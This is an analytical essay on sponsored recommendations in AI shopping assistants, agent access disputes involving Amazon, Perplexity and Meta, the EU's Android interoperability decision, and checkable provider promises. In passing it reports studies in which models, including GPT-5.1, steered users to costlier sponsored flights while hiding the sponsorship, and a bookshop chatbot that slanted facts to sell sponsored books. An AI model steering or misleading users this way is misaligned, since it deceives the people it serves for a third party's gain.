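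The results don't establish whether adverts on the search page influence the assistant's recommendations. Only about 2.4% of the recommendations (17% of 14.3%) had a sponsored listing without an organic one, which suggests that adverts matter little. But 40.9% were missing from the page, so they could not have had a sponsored listing there. Of the recommendations on the page, about 24% had one (14.3 divided by 59.1). Whether that share is high depends on how many of the page's other products were advertised. Even a high share would not prove that adverts influenced the assistant, because sellers tend to advertise products that already sell well, and an assistant might recommend them for that reason alone.

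The comparison covers only adverts on the search page, but Amazon also sells adverts inside the assistant. A seller's campaign might place a mattress in the conversation but not on the search page at that moment. The figures also don't measure how often the assistant chose Amazon's own brands, or whether its choices were cheaper or better than the top search results. A product the assistant finds beyond the first page of results may be exactly what the customer needs.

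Pope notes in *Amazon Alexa for Shopping Doesn't Care About Amazon Product Ranking* that the data also came from a single American account, so the customer's own history may have influenced the results. Autopilotbrand.com has something to gain from the finding, because sellers who believe that a high search ranking no longer gets their products recommended are more likely to pay for help with AI.

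In July 2026, Tom's Guide's *Shopping on Amazon or Walmart?* reported a different complaint from researchers, who said that Amazon's and Walmart's assistants hide American-made products. If so, the assistants poorly serve customers who care where a product was made, but the cause may not be a conflict of interest. An assistant could overlook American-made products because they cost more or because their listings don't mention the country of origin. The complaint would be evidence of steering if the assistants favoured imports on which the retailers earned more, even when the customer had asked for American goods and suitable ones were available.

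### Adverts in other companies' assistants

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults using the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. More expensive subscriptions had no adverts. OpenAI places the adverts below the answer, labels them "Sponsored", and says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe might see an advert for a grocery delivery service below the answer, whereas Alexa may name the sponsor as one of its suggestions.

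Keeping the advert below the answer makes it easier for the user to ignore, and easier for an outsider to check whether advertising changes the answer. But OpenAI still has an interest in keeping people in conversations that attract advertisers. A chatbot could prolong such a conversation by asking another question about the user's kitchen, without recommending a sponsor.

In September 2026, Amazon was running an American pilot that let advertisers buy space in ChatGPT through Amazon's advertising system, Adams (2026) reported in *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*. Delta Vacations was among the first to try it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first*. Customers who leave Alexa for ChatGPT because of the adverts may therefore still see adverts sold by Amazon.

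OpenAI has also earned commission on purchases. Under Instant Checkout, which it launched in September 2025, merchants paid a fee for each sale completed in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But where several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT took account of whether a merchant offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. So a merchant that paid commission could gain an advantage over one that did not. The convenience of buying within the chat is a legitimate reason for this preference, but OpenAI also earned money from those purchases. Amazon makes a similar choice among merchants for its Buy Box.

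Google sells adverts that can appear above, below or within the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, with a "Sponsored" label. It has also tested adverts in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google has long said that buying adverts does not improve a website's place in its unpaid results. Even with a label, an advert inside a summary is harder to separate from the text than one below it. Google said in January 2026 that it had no plans for adverts in Gemini, its separate chatbot.

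Microsoft has taken a middle course in Copilot, putting labelled adverts below the answer but adding a sentence that links the advert to the conversation. That sentence can explain why users are seeing a particular hotel. It also makes the advert sound much like the advice, so users may give it some of the same trust.

Subscriptions reduce a provider's incentive to steer users only if they replace income from advertising and sales. Anthropic charges for its larger plans and has promised to keep adverts out of Claude, including the free version. Prime members pay Amazon, yet Echo Show devices with Alexa+ carry adverts, including full-screen videos that start playing without sound. Prime includes faster delivery and a more capable assistant, but Amazon still earns money when that assistant recommends a sponsor.

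### How companies use what people say

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2023) tested whether using an Echo affected the adverts people saw elsewhere. They set up speakers with new accounts and gave most of the accounts an invented interest, such as fashion or pets, by installing and using popular Alexa apps on that subject. One account with no such interest served as a control.

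The researchers then visited websites using a browser linked to each account. Many websites auction their advertising space while the page loads, and part of the auction can run in the visitor's browser, where the researchers could read the bids. Advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for accounts with an invented interest as for the control. The researchers also requested the data Amazon held on the accounts and found that the company had inferred advertising interests from what the speakers had been used for.

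The thirtyfold difference was the largest, not a typical one, and bids vary for many reasons. The companies that made the Alexa apps also collected data, so Amazon may not have caused every difference. But the accounts were new and differed in how the researchers used the speakers, so the experiment is good evidence that using an Echo affected the adverts people saw on other devices. It does not show that the inferred interests changed Alexa's own recommendations.

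Amazon replied that it did not use voice recordings to target adverts, but that a record of a purchase or a song played through Alexa could inform them. An advertiser who wants to reach dog owners needs only a record of who ordered dog food. Amazon could therefore keep a promise not to use recordings and still get most of the commercial value from a conversation.

Providers can also use recordings to improve their assistants, a use that was at issue in a settlement the FTC and the US Department of Justice announced in May 2023. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to honour some parents' requests to delete them fully. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and stop using it to train its software, but it denied breaking the law, and no court decided whether it had. The government argued that the recordings were valuable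 because children speak differently from adults, so Amazon could use them to help Alexa understand children. Here the conflict with parents' wishes came from the provider's interest in a better product rather than from advertising.

Conversations with newer assistants reveal more than an order for dog food. Someone planning a diet with a chatbot may describe their weight, budget and worries in a single message. Companies have adopted different policies on using such material:

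- Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose adverts on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Users cannot opt out, though Meta excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics.
- OpenAI matches adverts to the current conversation. It may also use past chats unless the user turns personalisation off, but says it does not give conversations to advertisers.
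- Amazon's pizza advert relies on what a customer has told Alexa before, and prompts in sponsored listings use its data on shopping.

Withholding conversations from advertisers protects users, but clicking on an advert can still reveal what a user was discussing. A company that pays to reach people asking about debt can guess why someone who clicked its advert has come, even though it never sees the chat. It can then decide what to offer that person, and at what price.

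## Who decides which AI agent a person may use?

A customer who is tired of sponsored suggestions in Alexa for Shopping could use another company's agent to shop on Amazon instead, but only if Amazon allows it. The maker of a phone's operating system has similar power because it decides whether a rival's assistant can listen for a wake word or work inside other apps. An assistant that can do neither is not much use.

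### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop for its user. In November 2025 Amazon sued to keep the Assistant out of its online store. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against the Assistant (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*).

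On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when an agent shops there. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks for AAA batteries. Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's page like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) stated that Perplexity's servers never access Amazon's directly, and the judges found that this matched both companies' accounts.

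The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read this as meaning a person, and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions, which did not amount to accessing Amazon's servers, so the judges treated the user as the one who accessed them. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but it too applies only to whoever causes the access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

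Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more, and that Perplexity itself had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

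The ruling therefore protects agents less than it first seems to. It depends on Comet running on the user's machine, so a company whose own servers opened Amazon's pages would have a weaker defence. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's provider helps. Nobody knows how much help would make the provider, rather than the user, the one acting.

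Goldman also asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be breaking its terms. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer for using an agent to buy batteries, but it could close the account, and someone with a Prime membership and years of e-book purchases might give up the agent to avoid that risk.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it, because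 the August decision depended on what those servers do.

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

A shop can also refuse an agent it recognises. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to stop offering access to Amazon through the agent. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

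Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon said that Meta never told it that Muse would visit the shop, and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. It also alleged that Muse scraped account data and appeared to capture and store customers' login details.

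These concerns are serious because anyone who can log in to an Amazon account can see years of purchases and order more with a saved card. If an agent buys the wrong thing, or a criminal takes control of it, Amazon cannot easily tell those orders from the customer's own and will probably have to deal with the complaint. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because Meta keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use but not see. That should stop Muse from revealing a password, but the agent can still use one to place an unwanted order. Meta's statement is also consistent with Amazon's claim that Meta stores the login details.

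Amazon's other complaint is that agents bypass its personalised pages and suggest products without considering the customer's history. This is less convincing as a defence of customers, since some of them may want exactly that. Amazon also has a commercial interest in those pages because it sells sponsored positions on them, which would have little effect on an agent told to find the cheapest suitable pack. Such an agent would also draw customers away from Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon credits with billions of dollars in sales. Bishop sees the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

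Both motives favour a block, so the block is not evidence of which one mattered more. Amazon's treatment of an agent that identifies itself and never stores a password would be better evidence, because such an agent would raise much smaller security concerns but threaten advertising just as much. Amazon publicly asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse altogether rather than fix particular faults. That fits the commercial explanation slightly better, although a company that has just discovered an unannounced agent in its customers' accounts might make the same request.

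Amazon argues that agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is partly sound, since customers may blame a restaurant when an app delivers its food cold. But people who use Muse on Amazon already have accounts there and could make the same purchases themselves. Amazon's Buy for Me feature shops at other retailers, so the principle would apply to Amazon too.

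It is reasonable to ask agents to identify themselves, but doing so also makes them easier to block. If shops turn away every agent that identifies itself, providers will be tempted to disguise theirs as human shoppers, which would make fraud harder to detect. Requiring agents to identify themselves would work better if shops also had to give a good reason for refusing one.

Customers who switch to an outside agent still face conflicts of interest. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose adverts, and any agent's provider could take commission from sellers. Being able to switch still helps, because a provider has more to lose from steering people who can easily leave. The Ninth Circuit gave this freedom some weight in its August opinion, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals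 Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

### Opening Android to rival assistants

Amazon's customers can shop elsewhere, but most people carry only one phone. Scott Morton (2026) argues in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that an assistant that works poorly on that phone has no other good way to reach the phone's owner. On Android, Google gives its own assistant, Gemini, abilities that others lack. "Hey Google" works at any time because a dedicated chip listens for it, and Google has not let other companies use that chip for their own wake words. Google also lets only the default assistant search the data that apps store on the phone, and a phone can have only one default assistant at a time.

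The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated, to give rivals free access to the operating-system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do to meet this duty for AI services on Android. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features.

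| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open on top of the current app and see what is on the screen | No |
| Wake-word detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a booking number during a call | Yes |
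| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Carry out tasks that an app makes available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in the background as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Models already on the phone | Use them on the same terms as Google's own services | No |
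| The rival's own models | Install and run them on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Users decide which assistants get access. Google must provide this access on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and cannot reserve it for the default assistant. When Google's own services gain a new ability within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Google also may not use cumbersome settings to put rivals at a disadvantage. Scott Morton had stressed this risk because platforms have previously undermined users' choices with repeated warnings and permission requests.

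The main dates are:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft terms for certifying assistants.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.
- 1 August 2027: Google must have opened all 11 features, apart from the use of several wake words at once.
- 1 August 2028: Users must be able to call several assistants by their own wake words on the same phone.

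The decision's last deadline concerns concurrency, which Google refused to allow on Sonos's speakers. The decision applies to Android mobile devices, so it does not help smart speaker owners.

According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the measures are legally binding, but the proceedings did not assess whether Google had broken the DMA and could not lead to a fine. Google can challenge the decision in court. A separate decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines from January 2027. Chatbots that offer search are also eligible to receive the data.

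Phone manufacturers can still choose the default apps and charge for the placement. People who never change their settings may therefore get the assistant whose provider paid the most, even if its rivals work equally well. The decision helps people who already want another assistant, but many others will never look for one.

### Should Google certify its rivals?

Google objected that the measures could weaken "vital privacy and security guardrails" that protect millions of people in Europe, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger is real. With screen automation, an assistant can read a shopping list in one app, open a supermarket's app in the background and order everything on the list. A badly designed or malicious assistant could use the same ability to buy things the user didn't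 want. Asking users for consent only partly protects them, because few people can judge how well a company has secured its agent.

The Commission responded by letting Google limit five of the features to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. Independent organisations, as well as Google, will be able to certify assistants, and Google cannot add commercial conditions. The choice of features is a little odd, since an assistant may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to use the microphone and camera. For the microphone and camera, the Commission relies on the same consent rules that apply to Google.

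Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the five features include most of what makes an agent useful. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious, immediate harm. Some criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google has its own conflict of interest, because every assistant it certifies will compete with Gemini.

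The Commission had been stricter with Apple. In an earlier decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, it insisted that a gatekeeper could not decide at its own discretion who benefits from the DMA. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission may now consider AI agents riskier than such devices. If so, the distinction is sensible, since an agent can make purchases for its user and a pair of headphones cannot. That risk justifies having someone examine the agents, but it does not justify giving Google so much control over the examiners.

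It may also be hard for outsiders to tell whether Google is treating rivals fairly. An April 2026 draft of the decision would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. The draft also set most deadlines for early 2027, while the final decision gives Google several more months in which only Gemini has full access.

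### Apple's missing Siri

Apple responded to the same duty by not launching its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. On 8 June 2026 it said that regulators had rejected all its proposals, and it gave no date for a European launch (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple had wanted other assistants to reach the phone's features through software it called a Trusted System Agent. It warned that the DMA would otherwise force Apple to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device".

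The Commission disputes this account. It says Apple could not develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption, which the Commission refused. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter on 30 June in a call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. A headline described the talks as constructive (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported in mid-August that Apple and the Commission were still giving different explanations for the delay.

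Without Apple's full proposals, it is hard to say who is right. Withholding Siri AI does help Apple legally, because the DMA requires equal access only to features that a gatekeeper's own services use. Apple therefore does not have to give rivals access to abilities that no Apple service has in the EU. Google did the opposite, launching Gemini first and dealing with the DMA afterwards. As a result, Europeans with Android phones already have one capable assistant and should get a choice of them in 2027, while those with iPhones have neither.

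Apple also loses by waiting, because a new assistant gives people a reason to buy a new phone. Scott Morton expects Apple not to want to wait long, given the size of the European market. She also wants the Commission to examine the AI partnership that Apple and Google announced in January 2026. If Google's technology powers the assistants on both main kinds of phone, people who switch from one to the other may have less choice than they think.

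### Remedies in the United States and Japan

American courts have focused on contracts rather than technical access. Google paid Apple, other phone manufacturers, browser companies and mobile networks tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and in September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He also barred Google from requiring manufacturers to install Gemini as a condition of getting Google's app store. Some manufacturers had complained to the European Commission about this kind of tying.

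The judge still allowed Google to pay for placement, and later limited contracts for default positions to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February. Under these remedies, a manufacturer could install ChatGPT next to Gemini, but Google would not have to give ChatGPT the same access to the phone. The European decision guarantees that access but does not restrict the sale of default positions. A new assistant probably needs both placement and access, because people have to come across it and then find that it works.

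Japan's law on smartphone software took full effect in December 2025. Apple then let iPhone users in Japan set the side button to open another company's voice assistant instead of Siri. This makes a rival quicker to reach, which matters for something people use many times a day. But this change is much smaller than Europe's, because opening an assistant with a button does not let it work inside other apps.

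### Are ChatGPT and Claude virtual assistants?

The Android and Siri disputes arose because the Commission has designated both companies' operating systems under the DMA. The law also lists "virtual assistants" as a type of service that can make a company a gatekeeper. But the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, counts 23 designated services, none of them virtual assistants. Even Alexa and Siri, the kind of product lawmakers had in mind, have not been designated.

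*Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, sets out the law's two-part definition of a virtual assistant. The assistant must be able to process demands, tasks or questions, whether people speak, type or gesture. In response, it must also provide "access to other services" or control "connected physical devices".

ChatGPT and Claude clearly meet the first condition. Some commentators say that they fail the second because they mainly answer questions themselves. That fairly describes a chatbot explaining how a battery works, but not one ordering batteries from a shop. The more such products act as agents, the better they fit the definition, though the Commission would still have to decide whether an occasional purchase is enough. ICLE, a think tank, points out that if AI services fit none of the existing categories, they cannot make their providers gatekeepers, however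 large they grow.

The Commission concluded in April that the DMA did not need revision, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. By June, large technology companies were giving it user numbers for their assistants, according to *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026). These numbers matter because designation usually requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, among other conditions. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any of the assistants.

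It did designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks the service creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. But the Digital Services Act does not forbid OpenAI from favouring its own products.

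The DMA bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products above other companies' similar products. Its definition of ranking includes what a virtual assistant recommends, even if the assistant presents only one result. If the Commission designated Alexa, the ban would apply to a spoken recommendation of Amazon Basics batteries. Amazon would also have to make it easy to change defaults that lead to its own services, such as Amazon Music. It is less clear whether the law would address an assistant favouring an outside sponsor, though it requires gatekeepers to rank products on fair and transparent conditions.

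According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, these rules already cover AI features that are an integral part of a service the Commission has designated. An assistant inside such a service may therefore fall under the rules without a new decision. Amazon's marketplace is designated, so the rules would probably apply to Alexa for Shopping if Amazon built it into its European shops.

The Commission can also use ordinary competition law, which applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a virtual assistant. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta for excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. By April 2026 it had sent Meta a second set of charges and was considering an interim order requiring Meta to readmit them. Five months later, Amazon shut out Meta's agent.

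## What could a provider promise, and how would a breach show?

No assistant has yet been designated under the Digital Markets Act, so users depend heavily on providers' promises. A behavioural commitment is a public promise about how an assistant will act, stated so that anyone can recognise a breach. How close a company's promises come to that depends on what they forbid, whom they bind, whether outsiders can check them and what happens if the company breaks them.

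### OpenAI's promises about adverts

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles on 16 January, a few weeks before the first adverts appeared. The most precise is "answer independence", under which adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and labelled. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and always offer a way to avoid adverts. The last principle, that OpenAI puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, is much vaguer.

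Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worded the main promise differently. "We will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The published promise protects users better, because OpenAI would break it even if adverts changed the answers by accident, whereas it would break Altman's version only by taking money for the influence. Neither version mentions the provider's own products.

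According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Outsiders can therefore ask the same question with adverts on and off and compare the answers. This comparison would not detect a model that favoured advertisers in both cases.

In March OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence of independence, because users can keep trusting answers that have changed. In Tang and Shin's experiment, half the people who received adverts did not notice any advertising language.

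Some of OpenAI's rules about where adverts may appear are easier to check. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar adverts from conversations about a real person's serious financial hardship, so a researcher can tell ChatGPT about unpaid rent and see whether an advert follows. But the rule covers only adverts, so it would not stop a model from suggesting a payday lender in its answer, as many models did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

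Such rules can also change quickly. In January OpenAI said adverts would not appear near topics such as health during its test. The November policies keep adverts out of conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and they let approved American advertisers promote supplements, hospitals and health insurance. This exclusion seems narrower than the January one. OpenAI did not break the earlier rule, which applied only to the test, but a user who read that rule in January could easily have expected it to last.

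The penalties in these policies apply to advertisers. OpenAI can reject a misleading advert or close the advertiser's account, and users can report adverts they find misleading. OpenAI doesn't say in its own principles what it would owe users if an advert influenced an answer.

### What businesses may tell the model to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says a model must not pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal of its own. In one example, a user who is short of money and needs help only with emails and small coding questions is considering a paid plan. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough. This rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither a business nor a user can override it.

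Another rule forbids the model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop sold its sponsored books this way. But that agenda belonged to the shop, and the Model Spec gives businesses a lot of freedom. In one example, a shop's assistant doesn't volunteer information about competitors, and steers customers who ask about them back to the shop's products. A business can even override the default of honesty with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI's separate usage policies may forbid the resulting deception.

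OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) describes the company's commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

This makes some of Wu and colleagues' results look worse than others. When GPT-5.1 recommended an expensive flight because a booking site had encouraged it to favour sponsors, it was arguably following the Model Spec. But nobody had told it to hide the sponsorship, and by default a model should not withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. GPT-5.1 usually hid it, which seems to fall short of the Model Spec. OpenAI does say that its models do not yet follow the Spec fully.

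Asking the model will not settle whether it has such instructions, because by default it keeps the text of a business's instructions private and should refuse to confirm or deny the confidential parts. OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, with a few examples of each rule. It also acknowledges that some of its commitments concern its intentions in training, which go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

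Outsiders also have to trust that the published document is the one OpenAI uses. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that a company's statement that it has published its full rules is worth little unless the company also commits to keep publishing them. Otherwise it could switch to secret rules the following year without breaking a promise.

### Anthropic's promise to have no adverts

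Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, promises that Claude will stay free of adverts. Under this promise, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers will not influence Claude's answers or place products in them that users did not ask for. The promise about links is easy to check, since a single sponsored link would break it. Outsiders would find influence on answers as hard to detect at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

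The two companies disagree about whether separating adverts from answers is enough. Anthropic argues that even separate adverts give a provider a reason to keep people talking to the assistant, and that advertising tends to spread once a company has revenue targets to meet. OpenAI replies in effect that adverts pay for access, and it promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic's position is easier to verify but costs the company revenue, and Anthropic accepts that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

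Anthropic's promise about adverts has gaps. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, and says that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any dealings with other companies. It also says that its revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts, but it does not expressly rule out taking a commission on a purchase that the user initiated. The promise also does not cover Claude recommending a more expensive Claude subscription.

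Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, partly fills the second gap. It tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people, apart from considering legal, financial or reputational harm to the company. It also lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them. Whether recommending a flight that costs $750 more counts as turning Claude against a customer is open to argument. (Claude 4.5 Opus, which Wu and colleagues tested, was released before this constitution.)

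Anthropic also reserves the right to change its mind, promising only to be transparent about its reasons. Such changes do happen. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that in 2024 Altman called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI announced its adverts less than two years later, after internal documents reportedly projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. Altman's remark was not a promise, but losses can put the same pressure on a promise with no end date or notice period.

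### Other companies' promises

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the code is meant to guide the models' development from 2027 and to keep humans in meaningful control of very capable AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked the code to growing concern about control across the industry. Such control does not prevent a provider from steering users, because an assistant that obeys its provider perfectly will also obey an instruction to favour a sponsor.

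When Perplexity introduced sponsored questions in November 2024, it made a promise much like Google's on unpaid search results. It said that its own software would write the answers and that sponsors could not edit them. Amazon's Branded Conversations, by contrast, will use information from the brand by design. Amazon's strongest published promises are its commitments to the European Commission, which don't cover Alexa's recommendations.

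| Promise | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Can outsiders check it? | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advertising principles | Adverts influencing answers | OpenAI, in ChatGPT | Partly, by turning adverts off | A deception case |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Models pursuing revenue for OpenAI | OpenAI's models; businesses keep much freedom | Behaviour yes, training aims no | Retraining, or a deception case |
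| Anthropic's statement on adverts | Sponsored links, and advertisers influencing answers | Anthropic, in Claude | Links yes, influence partly | A deception case |
| Microsoft's draft code | Mainly loss of human control | Microsoft's own models, from 2027 | Not until it takes effect | Still a draft |
| Google's promise on search adverts | Adverts improving unpaid rankings | Google, in search | Partly | A deception case |
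| Amazon's EU commitments | Unequal treatment of sellers in the Buy Box | Amazon, in its European shops | Yes, through a trustee | A fine of up to 10% of turnover |

The deception cases in the table are possibilities under American law. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, points out that Microsoft's principles are voluntary but that the FTC can act if a company's public statements about AI differ materially from its practice. The FTC can only do this if the statement is specific enough to be false. Courts usually treat a vague boast as sales talk, so a company that makes a precise promise takes on more legal risk than one that says it cares about its users. Even an honest provider therefore has a reason to stay vague. But in Hagiu and Jullien's model, an honest provider loses customers if it cannot prove its honesty, so it also has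 a reason to be precise.

### Rewriting "we put users first"

OpenAI ended its January announcement by saying that its "commitment to putting users first" would not change. That promise would be hard to disprove. A provider whose assistant always recommended a sponsor could say that users like the sponsor's products. According to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*, OpenAI ranks user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue, in that order. The ranking is more informative, but outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had followed it only by seeing a decision in which these aims conflicted.

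A checkable version could read: "For the same request and the same products, changing which seller pays us will not change which product the assistant recommends." Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the promise has to be about how often they recommend each product:

|P(A recommended when A's seller pays) − P(A recommended when B's seller pays)| ≤ t

Here A and B are competing products, P is the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends A, and t is the largest difference the provider allows itself. Suppose the assistant recommends Duracell in 62% of conversations when Duracell is the sponsor and in 48% when Energizer is. The difference is 14 percentage points, so a provider that promised at most two has broken its promise, whatever caused the difference.

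If t is zero, ordinary randomness will look like a breach, but if it is two percentage points, an assistant that handles 100 million battery orders could move up to two million of them towards a sponsor without breaking the promise. So a provider should publish t in advance, along with the kinds of request it covers.

An assistant could keep this promise and still serve people badly, for example by picking batteries at random, or by always choosing the most expensive pack because the provider earns a percentage of every sale. Preventing the second problem would require another promise, such as recommending the cheapest of the products that meet the user's stated needs equally well.

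Amazon could not make the promise about Alexa's whole reply, because it sells places in the reply. But it could promise that removing the sponsored camera would leave the other suggestions, their order and their descriptions unchanged. Alexa then could not play down the alternatives either, as the bookshop's chatbot did.

Other common assurances can be rewritten in a similar way.

| Subject | Vague promise | Checkable promise | Example of a breach |
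|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "We are transparent about advertising" | Whenever the assistant suggests a product that earns us a payment from its seller, it says so before the user can order, and aloud if it is speaking | Alexa reads out a sponsored battery pack as if it were an ordinary result |
| A named purchase | "We respect your choices" | If the user names a product and a seller, the assistant buys it or explains why it can't, and suggests something else only if the user asks or the same product costs less elsewhere | The user asks for one airline and hears about a sponsor's flight at twice the price |
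| The provider's own products | "We treat all brands fairly" | Telling the assistant that another company owns our product does not change how often it recommends it | A house-brand pack drops from first to fourth place when the listing names another owner |
| Defaults | "You are in control" | We ask which music service to use during set-up, list the services in random order and never change the answer without permission | After an update, "play some jazz" goes back to the provider's own service |

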